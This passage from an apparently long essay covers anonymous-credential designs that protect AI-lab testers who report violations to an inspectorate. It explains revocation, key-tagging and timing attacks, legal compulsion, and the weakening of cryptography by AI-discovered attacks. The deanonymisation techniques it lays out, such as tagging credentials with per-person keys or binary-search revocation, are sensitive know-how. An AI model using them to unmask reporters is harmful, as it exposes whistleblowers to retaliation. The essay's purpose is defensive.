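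Before sending a report, the reporter's program downloads the changes since its last visit and updates the witness. Everyone downloads the same data, and the verifier needs only the current accumulator. In earlier methods, at least one party's work grew with the number of members or revocations. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya mention a scheme by Kim and colleagues that failed completely because excluded members could update their membership just as everyone else could.

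*Verifier-local revocation* requires no action from the holder. Each proof contains a tag made from the holder's secret, and the issuer sends verifiers a list of revoked secrets to test against it. Direct anonymous attestation uses the same kind of test to recognise keys that someone has published. This method is dangerous for whistleblowers because adding a holder's secret to the list blocks their future reports and reveals which past reports were theirs. In some schemes, the issuer has the value needed to test each holder's proofs from the start, so it can identify who wrote a report without revoking anyone's credential.

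| Method | What the reporter must do | When the lab could cut someone off | Main risk to anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Renew often | At the next renewal | Renewing just before a report |
| Status list | Download the list and prove that a hidden entry is valid | When the next list appears | Revealing the entry's number |
| Accumulator | Download changes and update a witness | Immediately | Receiving a different accumulator from everyone else |
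| Verifier-local list | Nothing | When verifiers receive the new list | Past reports become traceable |

### Silencing a suspect or a whole team

Suppose the lab hears that a journalist is asking about the hidden test result. It could revoke the credentials of the nine people who saw the result, before any of them contacts an inspectorate. If that looked too suspicious, it could dissolve the testing team, revoke all 40 testers' credentials and issue new ones that identify them only as employees. The testers could still report, but they could no longer prove that they were in a position to know about the result.

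The lab can also use revocation to search for a reporter who has already written. Suppose it revokes the credentials of 20 of the 40 testers. If the same author then sends another valid proof, they are among the other 20. Repeating this with half of the remaining suspects each time would identify the author in at most six rounds, if the lab could tell whether each new proof was valid. A reporter can defeat the search by proving their role once and signing later messages with the reply key from the first report.

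An inspectorate could require the lab to record every revocation in a public log, listing the person's team but not their name. If 10% of staff leave each year, the testing team should lose about four people a year. Nine revocations in a week would be more than two years' worth of departures, and inspectors could ask to meet the nine people. The inspectorate could also require a 90-day delay before a revocation takes effect, so that a tester who heard about it could still report in time.

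An even better design would let reporters prove that their credential was valid when the events took place. The public log would keep old accumulators, so a tester who had saved their witness for 30 June could prove they were on the testing team that day, even if the lab revoked the credential in July. The inspectorate should limit reporters to set dates, such as the last day of each quarter, because an unusual choice of date could identify the reporter.

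This makes stolen credentials harder to deal with, since a thief could also prove that the credential was valid in June. The log therefore needs a separate entry for theft that invalidates the credential for all dates. The lab could abuse that entry as well, so only the credential's owner should be able to request it, in person, from someone other than the employer.

### Whether former staff should keep a credential

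If a credential stops working when its holder leaves, the lab can silence a suspected whistleblower by firing them. Some former employees hold grudges, and their knowledge becomes outdated, but a verifier can take both into account if the proof shows that the person has left.

A credential could say "employed until" a given date, but revealing the exact date could identify the reporter. About 300 of the lab's 3,000 staff leave each year, so if departures are spread evenly over 250 working days, there is a 30% chance that nobody else left on the same day as the reporter. For one of the four testers who leave each year, there is a 99% chance that no other tester left that day. The reporter should instead prove a range, such as "left within the past two years", which would cover about 600 people, including about eight testers.

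Reporters could also prove "worked here at some point in the past two years" without showing whether they have left. That claim covers about 3,600 people, so it also protects current staff slightly better. An inspectorate that needs to know whether a problem is continuing could ask for proof of current employment, but only if the report depends on it.

The lab might refuse to issue an exit credential to a tester it dismissed. Proofs based on old accumulators avoid this problem because the tester needs only their old credential, saved witness and the public log. They should store copies somewhere the lab can't reach before handing back their laptop.

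### Giving each person a different signing key

The simplest way to trace an anonymous credential is to tamper with it when issuing it. In a *tagging attack*, the issuer signs each person's credential with a different key. The verifier needs the matching public key to check the proof, so the key that works reveals who made the proof.

The small blind signature from earlier shows how this defeats even a perfect mask. The lab's public key was n = 33 and e = 3, and its secret key was d = 7. Suppose the lab gives one suspected tester e = 7, with d = 3, and uses the original numbers for everyone else. The tester picks the serial number 5 and the mask 2, and sends 5·2⁷ mod 33 = 13. The lab returns 13³ mod 33 = 19, and dividing by the mask gives the token (5, 26).

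The lab never saw the serial number, 5, or the signature, 26. But 26⁷ mod 33 = 5, while 26³ mod 33 = 20, so the token (5, 26) is valid only with the suspect's key, e = 7. A colleague with the same serial number would have received (5, 14), which is valid with e = 3.

The lab could find one tester among 40 using only seven keys. It could divide the testers into groups of five or six, with one key per group, and regroup them at the next renewal so that no two people who had shared a key shared one again. If a reporter sent one report with each credential, and the text made it clear that the same person wrote both, the two keys together would identify the reporter.

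An accumulator allows the same attack, since the lab could show each tester a different "current" value. Expiry dates and any other field the issuer chooses also allow it if the reporter has to reveal them.

Tagging staff by signing their credentials with different keys works only if verifiers accept several keys. Using a single public key for all staff, fixed for a long period, would prevent this. A tester's program would check a new credential against that key straight away. If the lab had used another key, the check would fail, and the tester would have evidence of tampering before sending anything.

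The lab might still show one tester a false copy of the published key, but an open log makes this difficult. The log's operator adds each key and each accumulator to a list that can only grow, and publishes a hash of the whole list. Independent organisations sign the hash, and the tester's program accepts a key only if several of them have signed the same hash.

Frequent key changes can cause the same harm even if the lab is honest. If the lab changed its key every week and staff renewed their credentials at random times over a year, a proof would narrow the possible reporters from 3,000 people to about 60. Changing the key once a quarter and having everyone renew on the same day would avoid this.

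Checking the key is harder when only the issuer can verify its own credentials. Cloudflare notes that the IETF's current candidates for anonymous credentials are mostly of this type, because they were designed for websites that limit automated requests. For an inspectorate to verify these credentials, the issuer must share its secret key, which would also let the inspectorate forge credentials for reporters who don't exist. The holder can't check the credential alone, and needs a zero-knowledge proof from the issuer that the credential was made with the published key. BBS avoids both problems because anyone can check a credential with the public key.

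### Matching the issue of a credential to a report

The timing of collection can identify a reporter even if the credential itself is perfect. Suppose half of all reporters collect their credential on the day they use it, and that other collections happen about once every ten working days across the lab's 3,000 staff. If exactly one person collects a credential on the day a report arrives, there is about a 91% chance that they wrote it, even though anyone with a credential could have produced the proof.

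The same evidence is much weaker when more staff renew routinely. If all 3,000 staff renewed once a year on random working days, about 12 would renew each day, and on a day with 12 renewals each of them would have about a 4% chance of being the author. Renewing all staff credentials automatically on the same fixed day would make the timing uninformative.

Some systems make users request a credential just before using it, which allows the two events to be matched by timing. *Anonymous credentials* describes a version of Privacy Pass in which the website sends the user a random challenge, and the user then requests a credential that contains it. This stops people from stockpiling credentials, but it puts the request and the use seconds apart. It also fails whenever the issuer is offline, so a lab that ran the issuer could block every report by switching it off. An inspectorate should let reporters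 collect credentials months ahead and put its own challenge in the proof rather than in the credential.

If the issuer and the verifier secretly work together, BBS still prevents them from matching a proof to a credential, but they can compare other information, such as collection times, internet addresses and the text of the report. The verifier can also ask the reporter to prove more facts, such as their office or length of employment, and the issuer can count how many credentials match. The reporter's program should use published staff numbers to show how many people would still match after each new claim, and warn the reporter before that number becomes small.

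An inspectorate that both issues credentials and receives reports is in this position without colluding with anyone. It should give the two jobs to separate offices and delete collection times as soon as it has checked them for errors.

### Court orders for records

A court can order an issuer to hand over its records. For BBS credentials, these would show who collected a credential, when, and with which attributes. This reveals little if every employee has one. Credentials in ordinary formats are riskier because the court could also match the issuer's copy of a signature to one the verifier has kept.

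Orders that change what an issuer or software company does in future are more dangerous. A court or security agency could require an issuer to tag one person's next credential, or require a software company to send that person a version of its program that saves the random numbers it generates. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email provider, to hand over the key that protected all its customers' connections, because investigators wanted one customer's data. Lavabit's owner shut the service down. A public key log wouldn't prevent such an order, but it would make secret tagging much harder. Dividing the signing key among issuers in several countries would force the agency to obtain orders in more than one of them.

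Some schemes are designed to let courts trace people. Chator and colleagues describe *fair blind signatures*, which let a judge link a signature to the session in which the user obtained it. Cryptographers developed them after others had warned that untraceable electronic money would make "perfect crimes" possible. An issuer could use this variant and still truthfully advertise that it uses blind signatures, so anyone advising reporters should check which kind it uses.

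A legal order could also force the verifier, such as an inspectorate, to hand over the report, the proof, any nullifiers and perhaps the connection log. Legal immunity may protect an international body from such an order, but a newspaper or a national regulator will usually have to rely on not having kept the data.

### If the employer later obtains a reporter's key

A lab might search a suspect's laptop years after a report, or a court might order the suspect to unlock a phone. Whether either step identifies the report's author depends mainly on whether the proof contained a repeatable tag.

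Plain ring signatures, BBS proofs without a nullifier and fully anonymous group signatures contain no tag that the lab could recompute from a member's key, so the reporter stays hidden even if the lab seizes that key. The opener can still identify the signer of a group signature.

A linkable ring signature contains a tag that anyone with the signer's key can recompute. A credential with a nullifier has the same weakness, but the lab can exploit it only if it has also seen the nullifier, which an inspectorate can keep confidential.

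A tester needs the same secret in each new credential so that they can't report one matter twice under different tags. A secret seized in 2030 could therefore expose a report from 2026. Deleting the secret after each report would prevent this but allow duplicates. Instead, the tester's program could replace the secret each year with its hash, prove in zero knowledge that it had done so, and delete the old secret. Someone who found the 2030 secret couldn't use it to recover earlier ones. The inspectorate would have to tolerate an occasional duplicate when a matter ran over the new year.

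A phone's security chip makes the secret hard to copy, but someone with the phone and its owner's fingerprint can still use the chip to compute a tag. Any of these proofs can fail to keep a reporter anonymous if the device still holds drafts, the reply key or the random numbers used to make the proof. A reporter should use software that erases the random numbers immediately, on a device that the employer has never managed.

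### Which proofs stay anonymous if the mathematics fails

A proof that could equally well have come from any member of a group stays anonymous no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Other proofs hide who made them only as long as nobody can solve a hard problem, such as deriving a secret key from a public one. The table below compares that risk with the risk of someone seizing a key. Its last column assumes that a new computer or algorithm can derive secret keys from public ones.

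| Proof | If the lab gets the reporter's secret key | If the hard problem fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ring signature | Author stays hidden | Author stays hidden |
| Linkable ring signature | All reports signed with that key are traceable | All authors are identifiable from the public keys |
| 2004 group signature | Author stays hidden from anyone without the opening key | All authors are identifiable with the member list |
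| BBS proof without a nullifier | Author stays hidden | Author stays hidden |
| BBS proof with the nullifier h^m₁ | Reports with known nullifiers are traceable | One person's reports can be linked, and named if the issuer stored h₁^m₁ unmasked |
| Credential with a nullifier made by hashing a long secret | Reports with known nullifiers are traceable | Author stays hidden unless the hash also fails |

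Quantum computers were long the main reason to worry about the last column, though none is yet large enough to be a threat. AI systems are now another reason. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme, and found a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither result affected a system in use.

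On 30 November the company published a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant standards for encryption and signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions. The attack is therefore not a practical threat to lattice-based ring or group signatures, though researchers will probably improve it.

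The news two days later could matter much more. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography now in use. The companies did not name the algorithms, and said the findings don't affect the quantum-resistant standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of Britain's cyber security agency called the discovery new and valid.

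Specialists disagree about what the models broke. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for systems that use most such curves or pairing-based cryptography, but still allows RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. Since the advisory doesn't mention a leap in quantum computing, Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers.

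Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency doesn't say in the new guidance that anyone has broken the listed algorithms. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin takes RSA's continued approval as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring large numbers.

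Hurst's objection is good, but a whistleblower can't take back a proof that becomes traceable, so it is safer to plan as if Valsorda were right. On that assumption, linkable ring signatures on 256-bit curves are the most urgent problem. The lab could derive each tester's secret key from the published list, compute the tags and identify who wrote old reports, all without access to anyone's laptop. The 2004 group signature would fail similarly, because an attacker could derive the opening key.

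Plain ring signatures and BBS proofs without nullifiers would still hide who made them, but new ones would lose their value as evidence. BBS relies on pairings, and anyone who could derive the issuer's secret key could create credentials for any number of fake testers. Email proofs could also be faked. DKIM signatures usually rely on RSA, but the Groth16 proof built around them relies on pairings, so a forger could fake the proof without forging the email's signature. Frigo and shelat's proof system checks ECDSA signatures, which use elliptic curves, although the proof system itself does not.

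An inspectorate could still accept RSA ring signatures and Chaum's blind RSA tokens, preferably with 3,072-bit keys. With keys of that size, a ring signature for 40 testers would be about 16 kilobytes. The inspectorate should also print or log the hash of every proof it received before December 2026, so it can later show that the proof predates any widely available attack.

The reporter's internet connection may be at greater risk than the proof. Tor, the best-known anonymising network, has long used one of the curves on Valsorda's list to agree on encryption keys. An agency that recorded a tester's traffic in 2026 might later decrypt it and find that the tester had contacted an inspectorate. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually combined with an older method. Whistleblowing sites and the anonymising services their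 users rely on should require that combination.

### State identity systems in Europe and China

The European Union promises unlinkability for its digital identity wallet without building it into the cryptography. The wallet's credentials contain fixed signatures, and its designers rely on short expiry and rules against collusion to stop organisations from comparing them. According to Cloudflare, the wallet's technical framework describes short expiry as only a partial solution. As of October 2025, the designers had set aside single-use credentials as too complex to manage.

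Single-use credentials would stop two verifiers from recognising the same reporter, but they wouldn't stop the issuer from identifying the reporter. If a tester's wallet held 50 copies of an employment credential, each with its own signature, the issuer would still have signed all 50 and could trace whichever one the inspectorate received back to the tester. Only blind signatures or zero-knowledge proofs would prevent this.

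Cryptographers who commented on the framework wanted anonymous credentials for this reason. One obstacle was that a European catalogue of approved algorithms included RSA and ECDSA at the time, but not the signatures behind BBS. Cloudflare adds that governments may fear that a hostile state with a quantum computer could forge credentials, even if the scheme kept its users anonymous. The NSA's warning strengthens that objection to BBS, but it doesn't justify fixed signatures, because a zero-knowledge proof can hide an approved signature, such as ECDSA today or ML-DSA later.

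The dispute was still open as the wallets' launch approached. Germany plans to offer its wallet, an app called d-you, from January 2027. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026) reports that experts told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the wallet could lead to a loss of public trust and to *Überidentifizierung*, or over-identification, where services demand proof of identity they don't need. A whistleblowing site that asked for a wallet login just to keep out bots would be a clear example.

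China's national network identity service can hide users' identities from websites, but not from the state. Under rules in force since July 2025, a person can register with an official identity document and receive a "network number", a string of letters and digits that doesn't show their name, and a matching "network certificate". They can use these to log in to participating websites without providing a copy of their identity card. Registration is voluntary, but Chinese law already requires many online services to verify their users' real identities.

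The Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police, leads the system. The central service takes part in checking each identity, so it can link a number to a person, record where they use it and disable it. When the government published draft rules in 2024, Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, warned that the system would make it easier to monitor what individuals do online. Supporters reply that the system reduces leaks because hundreds of companies no longer need to store people's identity documents.

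That helps against criminals who steal data from websites. But for a tester at a Chinese AI company who wants to report a treaty violation that the government approved, the network number would work like a group signature whose opening key the police hold. A European tester whose wallet uses fixed signatures would be safer only while the issuer and the verifier obeyed the rules against comparing records. Under an international agreement, neither system should be the only way to obtain a credential, and an inspectorate would need to issue its own credentials to people who can't safely ask their employer or government.
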